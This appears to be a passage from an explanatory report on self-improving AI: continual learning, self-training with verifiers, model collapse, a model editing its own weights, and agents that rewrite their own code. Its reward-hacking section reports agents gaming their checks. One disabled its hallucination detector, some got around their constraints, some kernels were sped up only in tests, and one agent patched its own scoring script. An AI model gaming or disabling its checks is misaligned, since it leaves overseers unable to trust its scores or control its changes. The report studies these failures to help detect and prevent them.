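Loss of plasticity resembles the "ignorant surgery" that Parnas described in programs, since each change suits the current task but makes the whole harder to change. It seems easier to fix, at least in small networks. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny proportion of the least-used units to random starting values at each step. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn for as long as the team tested them. A standard penalty on large weights also worked well in the image tests. The team could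 not afford to repeat the study on large language models, so it is unclear how much loss of plasticity limits them.

The software and data around a model need maintenance too. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Technical debt is work that a team puts off, which leads to extra maintenance later. Suppose a delivery company's model uses another team's traffic forecasts, which always run 10% too high. Training sets the delivery model's weights to compensate. If the traffic team then corrects its forecasts, the delivery model gets worse, although nobody has changed it. Sculley and colleagues summed this up as "changing anything changes everything". Retraining the delivery model would fix the problem once someone noticed it.

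### Progress on continual learning

Continual learning means learning from new experience without losing old abilities or the capacity to learn more. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on an 8-billion-parameter language model. One test used monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, and the model had to learn the facts that had changed while retaining the rest.

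The method that learned the changed facts best rewrote the model's instructions and left its weights alone, but it made the model worse on unchanged facts. Another method, which trained the model to stay close to its earlier behaviour, worked well when the model moved between unrelated tasks. In the Wikipedia test, however, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, handled the Wikipedia changes without that decline, but did badly at predicting share prices from company filings, where the rewards were noisy. No method did well on everything, though larger models might behave differently.

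Continual learning has been more successful in narrower settings. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Factories like Bosch's produce too much sensor data to store in full and retrain on repeatedly. Continual learning lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration.

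Another approach puts the learning in the harness. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), all of The Memory Company, gave agents a store of written rules drawn from feedback on earlier tasks. Success rates rose as the store filled, for both Mistral Large and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, but stayed flat without the store. The models' weights did not change, so the agents improved only as far as they could find and apply the right rule.

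Richard Sutton, a co-author of the plasticity study, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) still lists lifelong memory without full retraining among the central open problems. The survey's view fits the evidence for language models better, because the cures Sutton has in mind have mostly worked in much smaller networks.

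### Programs and models compared

| Case | What changes | What supplies the correction | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program left alone | Its surroundings and its users' needs | Nothing | No upkeep, but the program gradually stops being useful |
| A program maintained | Its code, as well as its surroundings | Programmers or agents, guided by tests and complaints | Often most of the program's lifetime cost, plus the damage from careless changes |
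| A model left alone | The world and the questions people ask | Nothing in the weights, though web search can supply newer facts | No training, but more outdated answers |
| A model retrained | Its weights, or the whole model | New data and a loss or reward, which people choose and check | Up to millions of dollars in computation for a large language model, plus the risk of forgetting if training starts from the old weights |

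A model that isn't retrained goes stale, much as an unmaintained program does. The contrast between decaying software and improving AI therefore holds mainly when an unmaintained program is compared with a model that is retrained.

Retraining has two advantages over ordinary maintenance. Training from scratch discards any damage that has built up in the old weights, whereas maintainers usually keep most of the old code. More data and computing power can also make a model better at many tasks at once, while a program usually gains only the features that someone adds. But the harness and data pipelines carry over to the new model and still need upkeep, and by the scaling law, each further gain of the same size takes more fresh data than the last.

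## Training a model on its own outputs

People write a limited amount of new text. One way around this shortage is self-training, which means training a model on data, tasks or scores that it or another copy of it produced. Whether the model can learn anything new this way depends mostly on what happens between generating the data and training on it.

### One round of self-training

Most methods use some version of this loop:

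1. Collect problems, or have the model propose them.
2. Have the model generate one or more answers to each problem.
3. Check the answers with a verifier.
4. Keep the answers that pass.
5. Train the model on them.
6. Repeat with the new model.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 mathematics problems once each and gets 300 right and 700 wrong. A verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, or 35. The new training set has 335 answers, and 10.4% of them are wrong. Without the verifier, 70% would be wrong.

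More generally, let s be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

wrong share of the training set = f(1 − s) / (ts + f(1 − s))

The same verifier does much worse on harder problems. If only 5% of the model's answers are right, 49% of the accepted answers are wrong, and if only 1% are right, 83% of the accepted answers are wrong. Generating more answers doesn't help if the model can't solve the problem at all, because every accepted answer will be wrong. A verifier that works well on familiar problems can therefore fail on the ones the model most needs to learn from.

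If the model gets half the problems right in the second round and the verifier still accepts 5% of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls to 4.8%. But the model has learned from the 35 wrong answers that passed, and it may produce more like them. If the verifier accepts 20% of the model's wrong answers in the second round, the wrong share rises to 16.7%. This is reward hacking, and it can get worse while the model's real accuracy improves.

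When f equals t, filtering with the verifier has no effect. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) proves a version of this for models that write code. If a model accepts all of its own programs at the same rate, training on the accepted ones is equivalent to training on all of them.

### Why checking helps

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Researchers use the term "generation–verification gap" for how much better the accepted answers are than the model's answers overall. In the first round above, checking raises accuracy from 30% to 89.6%, a gap of 59.6 percentage points. Training on the accepted answers makes the model more likely to give such answers on its first try.

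A gap can exist even when the model is its own verifier. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that this gap tended to grow with the computing power used to train the model. They found almost no gap on factual questions, which makes sense, since a model that doesn't know who governs Pennsylvania can't check a proposed name either. When they repeated the loop, the gap shrank towards zero within a few rounds.

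Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable verifiers, followed by running the code, trained judges, and the model's own confidence. In the papers they survey, self-improvement tends to be strongest where the verifier is most reliable, although they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. They also describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of change in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round restored progress.

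### From board games to checkable rewards

Self-training had its first great success in board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaZero, a program that started from random play and was given only the rules of each game. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search through possible continuations usually found better ones. The program used this search to play against itself. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's moves and the winner of each game, which improved later searches. Within 24 hours, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go.

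The rules of a game are an ideal verifier because they always determine the winner correctly. In self-play, the opponent also improves at the same rate as the player. Most tasks people want a language model to do have neither advantage. *LongZero* (2026) traces the line of research from game-playing programs to language models that generate their own instructions, explanations and rewards.

*STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method for training a language model on its own reasoning. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning for a set of questions. The team kept the reasoning that led to the known answer, trained the model on it and repeated the process. When the model failed, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the model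 reached 72.5%, about the same as a model 30 times larger that had trained on the answers alone.

STaR requires human answer keys but not human explanations. It also accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. On a test with five options per question, a blind guess is right 20% of the time, so the answer key has a fairly high f as a check on the reasoning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also uses the model's failures. The model generates several answers to each problem, and a program checks them. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used this method without any examples of human reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from about 16% to more than 70%, and its answers grew longer as it began to check and revise its own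 work. Versions of this method are now the standard way to train models to reason.

Even a good verifier doesn't guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues cite coding experiments in which accuracy rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the rewards came from actually checking the programs. The usual methods for keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour did not prevent the collapse.

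Tasks such as writing essays or advice usually have no correct answer to check against. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had one model both write answers and grade them, then trained it to prefer the answers it had graded higher. Over three rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by another AI model, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The answers also became much longer, and AI judges tend to favour longer answers, so some of the gain may reflect length rather than quality.

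A model is likely to make the same mistakes when it judges its outputs as when it writes them. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. They cite work showing that rewards based on a model's confidence give too much credit to confident mistakes, so training reinforces the errors the model is least likely to detect.

### Models that set their own problems

All of these methods for language models need a supply of problems. In a proposer–solver system, the model writes the problems too. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one built around short computer programs. The model writes a program and an input for it, and a Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. The model then tries to work out one of these three parts from the other two. For example, it might predict the output or find an input that would produce a given output, and the interpreter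 can check either answer.

The model earns a reward for solving problems and another for proposing useful ones. The proposer's reward is:

- 0, if the solver always succeeds or always fails
- 1 − success rate, otherwise

A problem that the solver gets right on 2 of 8 tries scores 0.75, and one it gets right on 6 of 8 scores 0.25. This favours problems that are hard but still possible, and the favoured problems get harder as the solver improves.

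Three coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points across tests of programming and mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 15.2 points on mathematics, although this stage of training used only code. Its overall average was higher than those of earlier models trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people. The "zero" in "Absolute Zero" refers only to this stage, since all the models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text.

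*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the interpreter. Two copies of a model take turns training, one as the questioner and one as the solver. The solver answers each mathematics question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The questioner's reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers match the most common one. After three rounds, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 3.81 points higher on tests of general reasoning.

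In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for longer on a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by the third round, then fell to 34.60 by the tenth.

A growing share of the questions were invalid because they left out a condition or contained a contradiction. Among sampled questions, the valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse by keeping questions to which the solver gave somewhat inconsistent answers. Answers can be inconsistent because a question is hard, but also because it has no right answer. Only about 28% of the questions that passed the filter in the fifth round were valid.

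To test whether invalid questions caused the damage, Li and colleagues trained the model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version contained 507 invalid questions, and the other contained repaired versions of them. The model's final score was 46.54 with the invalid questions and 49.91 with the repaired ones. The invalid questions seem to have cancelled nearly all of the benefit of training.

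The questions also became repetitive. By the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample. R-Zero penalised questions with similar wording, but a problem repeated with different numbers or phrasing could go unpenalised.

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, teaches the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a fixed copy of the original model to detect repeated ones. It achieved its best score, 51.92, in the tenth round. Removing the check for invalid questions eventually caused performance to collapse, while removing the check for repetition caused a milder decline. The system needed outside help at the start because the solver learned to recognise invalid questions from labels written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. Most of the gain came early, with R-Quest reaching 51.64 within five rounds and adding only 0.28 points in the next five.

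Other systems show a similar range:

- *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, made most of its gains very early and little or no progress after the second round.
- *RemoteZero* (2026), which locates things in satellite images, improved from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds and was then levelling off. Adding new data allowed further gains, so the fixed supply of data probably caused the plateau.
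- *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about pictures, was still improving in the fifth round, when the experiment ended.

These experiments all used fairly small models. AI companies publish little about their own training, so published results may understate how long the loop can keep working with better verifiers and more computing power.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) offer one explanation for self-training, which they call "sharpening". A model can often recognise a good answer that it would rarely give first. It could generate a hundred answers and choose the best, but this takes a lot of compute. Training on the chosen answers makes them more likely, so the model needs only one try. On this account, self-training brings out an ability that the model already had.

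Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning does anything more, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each try succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models did better with one try, but with enough tries, sometimes hundreds, the original models solved more of the problems. Suppose the original model solves one problem on 50% of tries and another on 2%, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. With one try at each problem, the average chance of solving them rises from 26% to 45%. With 100 tries at each, it falls from 93% to 50%, because the trained model never solves the second problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied made models more reliable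 but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

There are two main replies. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the original models' successes came from faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. The trained models still did better when only answers with sound reasoning counted. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training in earlier studies was too short. After more than 2,000 steps of training on a wider range of tasks, a small model learned to solve some tasks that the original model failed however many tries it had.

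The evidence suggests that short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly sharpens abilities a model already has, and that longer and more varied training can do more. But the distinction between sharpening and adding abilities matters less than it may seem. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole proof about once in a million tries, which is effectively never. If training raises its reliability on each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. The model can now find a proof that was out of reach in practice, even though it could already do each step. AlphaZero shows how far this can go. It started by playing random legal moves, which could in principle produce a perfect game by chance, and reached superhuman play through training.

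Sharpening still has limits. It can't supply facts that are in neither the model nor the verifier's feedback. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that models can carry out some search procedures step by step but can't learn them from written examples of the search.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when models are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output, with no verifier. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

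When each generation of a model is trained on the previous one's outputs, rare topics disappear first. If 1 text in 1,000 mentions a certain bird, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained on a sample without the bird may never mention it, and then no later generation can learn about it. Small errors also add up, because each generation copies the previous one's errors and adds its own.

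In the main experiments, each generation's output replaced the previous training data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in every generation, the decline was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the models no longer collapsed.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average, and a first estimate from 100 real measurements has an error variance of 1. If each new model learns from 100 numbers generated by the previous one, and from nothing else, it adds a fresh error of the same size. After n generations:

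error variance = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = n

If the data accumulate instead, the nth batch is only 1/n of the total, so its error moves the estimate only 1/n as far:

error variance = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, whereas the variance in the first case reaches 100 after 100 generations. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same limit for linear regression, a common statistical method, and found similar behaviour in experiments with language and image models.

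That prevents unlimited decline, but the generated data in this example don't improve accuracy. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results use different standards for collapse, since the first concerns whether errors keep growing and the second whether they keep shrinking. Neither applies directly to self-training with a verifier, where the model trains on the better outputs instead of a random sample.

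### The claimed proof that AI cannot improve itself

In 2026, blog posts announced that a mathematical proof had shown self-improvement to be impossible for AI. They were referring to work by Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*. The argument treats each generation as learning from a mixture:

training data = α × outside data + (1 − α) × the current model's own output

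Zenil assumes that each new model is trained on a finite sample of this mixture to match it as closely as possible, and that α shrinks towards zero over the generations. Under these conditions, the model loses variety and drifts away from the real data. If α stays above some fixed minimum, an ideal model moves towards the real data instead. With α fixed at 0.1, for example, about 12% of its original error remains after 20 rounds.

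The proof therefore concerns a model that copies itself with almost no outside signal. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* points out that the popular versions dropped this condition. Zenil writes that the results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse".

Zenil's definition of outside data includes answers that an external verifier has approved and feedback from an environment or simulator. The theorem therefore does not apply to a loop that keeps a substantial share of such data, as Absolute Zero does by running every program.

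In a short remark, Zenil tries to extend the conclusion to imperfect verifiers, arguing that a trained judge would itself collapse, that models would learn to exploit a simple check, and that open-ended tasks have no perfect verifier. These dangers are real, but the theorems do not prove that they always outweigh the verifier's benefits. In the worked example at the start of this section, a verifier that accepted 5% of wrong answers still raised accuracy from 30% to 89.6%.

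The argument also assumes that a system must rely more on its own output as it becomes more autonomous, but a system can work without people and still get information from the world. For example, an agent that runs its own code or laboratory experiments learns whether they succeed. Models also don't always collapse when the share of outside data shrinks toward zero. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' setup, the original data make up a shrinking share of the total, but the error stays bounded because the earlier data remain.

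Another part of the proof uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which implies that a model can't gain information about the real world by training only on its own samples. This is correct, but a system can also improve by working out the consequences of information it already has. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but AlphaZero still had to play millions of games to become good at finding it.

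Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program improves it. Human programmers face the same limit, but they still improve programs by testing particular changes.

The theory gives good reason to think a completely closed loop will degrade. Chen and colleagues observe that no practical system needs to be completely closed, and that nobody yet knows how little outside information is enough. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) explores this question by adding a small number of human-written examples to the R-Zero loop.

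### A model that edits its own weights

In all of these methods, training code adjusts the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues had a model adjust its weights itself. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its weights through a Python session. The model could read and change the weights, examine its internal activity, and run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited and original versions on practice problems. The session blocked all ordinary training.

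The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems that the model had not seen. It increased one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type. That setting affects how quickly the influence of earlier text fades in those layers.

The edit seems to have worked mainly by helping the model finish its answers within the limit of 16,384 tokens. The original model often ran out of tokens, in one case after repeating a single sentence 549 times. In an earlier session with a shorter limit, it ran out on 80.5% of its answers, but 96% of the answers it finished were right. The improvement therefore looks more like sharpening than new mathematical skill.

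The paper's statement that accuracy "only rises" over eight sessions could be misread as cumulative improvement. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. Two of the three edits made it significantly more accurate, by 4.0 points in the second session and 6.6 in the eighth. But every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the previous one, so the second gain did not build on the first. The process also had an outside verifier, because software tested each edit on reserved problems with known answers before the model decided whether to submit it.

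Smaller versions of the model failed. The one with 2 billion parameters never made an edit. Those with 4 and 9 billion mostly added random noise to their weights, and the 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 27-billion-parameter model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and used the difference to choose what to change. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because each smaller model had only one session on its own weights. Under the same token limit as the smaller models, the largest one withdrew its edit. It succeeded in a later session, where shorter answers left time for more tests.

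In another experiment, the team damaged a copy of the model by filling eight rows of one weight matrix with large random numbers, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The intact model found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The intact model had also altered 19 healthy matrices, and when the researchers undid those changes, the copy's accuracy rose to 55.0%.

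The original model did all the editing in these experiments, so they do not show whether an edited model would be better at making the next edit.

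## Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent can edit its own harness and restart as the new version. The hard part is telling whether the new version is better.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very strict answer. His Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. It works on its task and at the same time searches for mathematical proofs about its own code. It makes a change once it has proved that:

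expected utility of changing now > expected utility of carrying on unchanged

Utility is a number that measures how well the machine achieves its goal. If the machine carries on unchanged, it might find a better change later, so the proof must show that changing now is better than searching further. The rule also covers the code that searches for proofs, so the machine could improve its own method of improvement.

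Srikanth and colleagues note that such proofs are generally impractical. A program might prove that a faster sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one. But to prove that adding "read the failing test before editing" to its prompt helps, a coding agent would need a mathematical account of how the language model responds to the line and of the repairs that users will request, and nobody has either. Even if the agent had both, some true statements about the code would have no proof, because of the incompleteness theorem proved by Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine.

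Later systems test a change instead of requiring a proof that it helps. They run the modified agent on some tasks and look at the score. This allows many useful changes that nobody could prove helpful, but also some that score well only through luck or reward hacking.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes the best-known system of this type, which the Tokyo company built in 2025 with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. The language model stays fixed while the harness evolves. Huxiu's *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), a Chinese article on how AI teaches itself, sets out the loop:

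1. The system keeps an archive of different versions of the agent.
2. It picks one version as the parent, guided by benchmark scores.
3. The parent reads its own source code and the logs of tasks it failed, then proposes a change and rewrites its code.
4. The system runs the new agent on a coding benchmark such as SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source projects.
5. If the new agent works at all, it goes into the archive and can become a parent, even if its score is low.

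The archive preserves changes whose benefits appear only later. For example, the leading agent might score 22% while another scores 18% but has a new tool for editing single lines of a file. A search that kept only the leader would lose the tool. With an archive, a descendant of the weaker agent can fix whatever lowered its score and overtake the leader.

The system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The system added to its own code finer editing tools, better ways of handling long contexts, and a procedure for writing several candidate repairs and comparing them. Engineers have added similar features to commercial coding agents by hand, which suggests that these changes are useful beyond one benchmark.

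Searching through many changes would probably help even if the agent making them never got better at it. To separate the two effects, the developers also ran a version with a fixed improver, which reached 39.0%, according to Huxiu. By this comparison, search alone accounts for 19 of the 30 points, and letting the improver evolve adds the other 11. It makes sense that an evolving improver would help, because rewriting an agent is itself a programming task. But early luck can affect the rest of a search like this, so the developers would need to repeat each version several times to be confident about the 11 points.

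Evaluation takes the most compute. Testing 80 new agents on 60 tasks would take 4,800 attempts, each of which can involve many calls to the model. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) found that the Darwin Gödel Machine took 8.8 times as long as their own method, which skips evaluation.

### AIDE²

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses skill at fixing software as a proxy for skill at improving agents. AIDE², the system used in the eight-day run at Weco AI, selects agents for their skill at AI research and engineering.

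Its inner agent receives working code and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a small model. It drafts solutions, debugs them and improves the promising ones until it has spent a fixed sum of money, then submits one. The outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier inner agents and rewrites the best one. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, which did at least as well as more expensive models on the same budget. The main run kept seven rewrites, and two further runs kept two and four.

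The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its work could descend from a single early draft. The final agent labels each draft with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and chooses between strategies with a rule called UCB1. In its standard form, the rule picks the strategy with the highest value of:

average result + √(2 ln N / n)

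Here N is the number of steps so far and n is the number that used that strategy. After 20 steps, a strategy with an average of 0.70 over 16 tries gets 0.70 + 0.61 = 1.31. One with an average of 0.60 over four tries gets 0.60 + 1.22 = 1.82, so the agent tries it next. Every five steps, the agent also takes its best solution so far and develops it under a different strategy.

The prompts also changed. The starting agent put its full history into every drafting and improvement prompt, and some of its runs crashed when the prompt exceeded the model's limit. The final agent uses a short summary instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark, which left more of the budget for trying solutions.

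Srikanth and colleagues report these scores on the four outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Agent built by Weco's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

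The gains over the starting agent are fairly convincing. The weather result is especially useful because none of the selection tasks resembled weather forecasting. The final agent found much the same improvement to the forecasting program in all three attempts, while the starting agent and the staff's agent each found a comparable one at most once.

Comparing the run's eight days with the staff's two years makes the result sound more impressive than it is. The run's agent and the staff's agent practically tied on FML-Bench, and on ALE-Bench the staff's agent did no better than the stripped-down agent the run started with. The run also used the staff's agent as its outer agent, so it drew on those two years of work.

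Weco has its own scale of self-improvement, which Huxiu summarises:

- Level 0: the loop runs, but people would improve the system faster by hand.
- Level 1: the loop improves the system more efficiently than people do.
- Level 2: the improved agent is also a better improver.
- Level 3: progress keeps speeding up on the same budget.

Weco claims only Level 1. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), an account of Weco's July report, quotes Weco as saying "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

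The final agent also shows signs of software decay. Srikanth and colleagues find its code complex and cannot tell which parts matter. For example, one rule is meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but when the team replayed the held-out runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice. The loop rewards higher grades but not simpler code, so Lehman's law of increasing complexity would predict this added complexity.

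### Reward hacking by self-editing agents

An agent that edits its own code may be able to edit the code that monitors it. Huxiu reports that when the Darwin Gödel Machine had the goal of reducing hallucinations (things a model makes up), it sometimes bypassed the mechanism for detecting them. If the score depends only on the detector, disabling the detector raises the score as much as fixing the problem and is often easier.

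When Sakana AI announced a new laboratory for this research, it listed related failures from two years of building such systems. Some edits passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and some agents found shortcuts around their constraints.

In AIDE², grading on hidden data helps guard against this. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, which the inner agent sees while it works. A loop that used the public score to select rewrites could have accepted them.

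Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a task the loop had never used. An agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and could see how fast the kernel ran in isolation. The team then put the kernel into a program that trains a model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed during training or kept less than half of the speedup.

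By this measure, the starting agent hacked in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32% and the staff's agent in 39%. Weco's July report had given 63%, 34% and 42%, according to Noqta. The drop from the starting agent to the final one is encouraging because the loop never selected for it directly. The gap between the final agent and the staff's agent is only about three cases, so it could easily be due to chance. The measure also counts cases where a kernel works well in a test and badly in a real program even though the agent didn't try to exploit the test.

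One of the agent's edits is harder to judge. The scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent added a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues remark that the agent repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair would also tend to raise the agent's own score, so it is little evidence of what the agent would do if an honest change didn't benefit it. The edit also suggests that the agent was not fully separated from its evaluator.

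### Other ways to choose changes

Even without reward hacking, an agent's progress can slow or stop if the loop keeps using the same benchmark. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that this happens once the agent has learned everything the test can measure. The name comes from evolutionary biology, where a species must keep adapting because its rivals do too. The Red Queen approach lets the evaluation criteria evolve along with the agents. This may remove the limit, but it makes scores from different rounds harder to compare, so developers still need a fixed test outside the loop to show that the agents are improving.

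Another system, RRSI, is designed to stop agents from adapting too closely to their benchmark. It limits the number of changes in each rewrite, according to Huxiu's survey of the field, *递归自我改进* (2026). A critic looks for changes that seem to target the benchmark, and a pruner removes changes that do too little or use too many resources. RRSI scored up to 6.0 percentage points higher than evolution without these limits on the tasks it optimised, and up to 4.3 points higher on five benchmarks of other kinds.

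ELITE, Ren and colleagues' method, runs no benchmark tasks while it evolves an agent. It first examines the agent's code for weaknesses and proposes several improvements. It then builds each improvement into a separate copy of that agent. One copy might get a better search tool and another a better way of recovering from errors.

Simple automatic checks discard any copy that doesn't run or lacks a required part. The language model then reads the code of the remaining copies and works out which changes complement, duplicate or conflict with each other. It combines the compatible changes into a single new agent. If this agent passes stricter checks, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise, the old parent stays.

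ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a variant that judges agents partly by how well their descendants do, reached 88.3% but took 3.2 times as long as ELITE. The three final scores differ by only one or two tasks, so ELITE did about as well in much less time.

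The method is "evaluation-free" only in that it doesn't use benchmark tasks. It still depends on automatic checks, and performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed them. Without benchmark scores, the model also has to rely largely on its judgment to recognise a good design by reading it. That probably works best for improvements that programmers already understand and have written about, because a really new idea may look no better than a bad one until someone tries it.

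### The improver test

None of these scores shows that an agent has become better at improving agents. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes.

The decisive test gives the original improver and the improved one the same starting agent, model and budget, then compares the agents they produce:

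gain in improving ability = score of the new improver's agent − score of the old improver's agent

The hyperagents experiment passed a version of this test, although part of the new improver's advantage came from repairing an output format. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison between 50.0% and 39.0% provides similar but less direct evidence. The improver kept changing during the search, so the comparison doesn't show how good any particular version was at improving others.

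Weco ran the most direct version of the test, which it calls the "ignition test". In three runs of 50 steps, the outer agent was the evolved agent that the main run had produced by its 47th step. In three more, it was the staff's agent. All six runs started from the same inner agent. The final grade averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the staff's agent. Runs with the evolved agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for runs with the staff's agent.

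Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were only three runs on each side. The evolved agent may make improvements faster but end up at the same level, or the apparent difference in speed could be noise.

More runs would settle the question, at a price. Suppose the final grades of similar runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the team wants to detect a true difference of 0.005. For the difference to be twice its standard error, each side needs:

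n = 2 × (2 × 0.01 / 0.005)² = 32 runs

If a 50-step run takes about four days, half as long as the 100-step run, the 64 runs would take about 256 days one after another. Running them in parallel would save time but not money. Self-acceleration would also require each new generation to pass the test against the previous one, so the cost would recur with every generation.

### The cost of checking

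Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured what self-improvement costs while an agent is doing other work. They gave agents 105 software tasks and 89 tasks in a computer terminal, one group at a time, and let them update themselves between groups using only what they had already done. They repeated this with two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and counted every token:

total cost = cost of doing the tasks + cost of self-improvement

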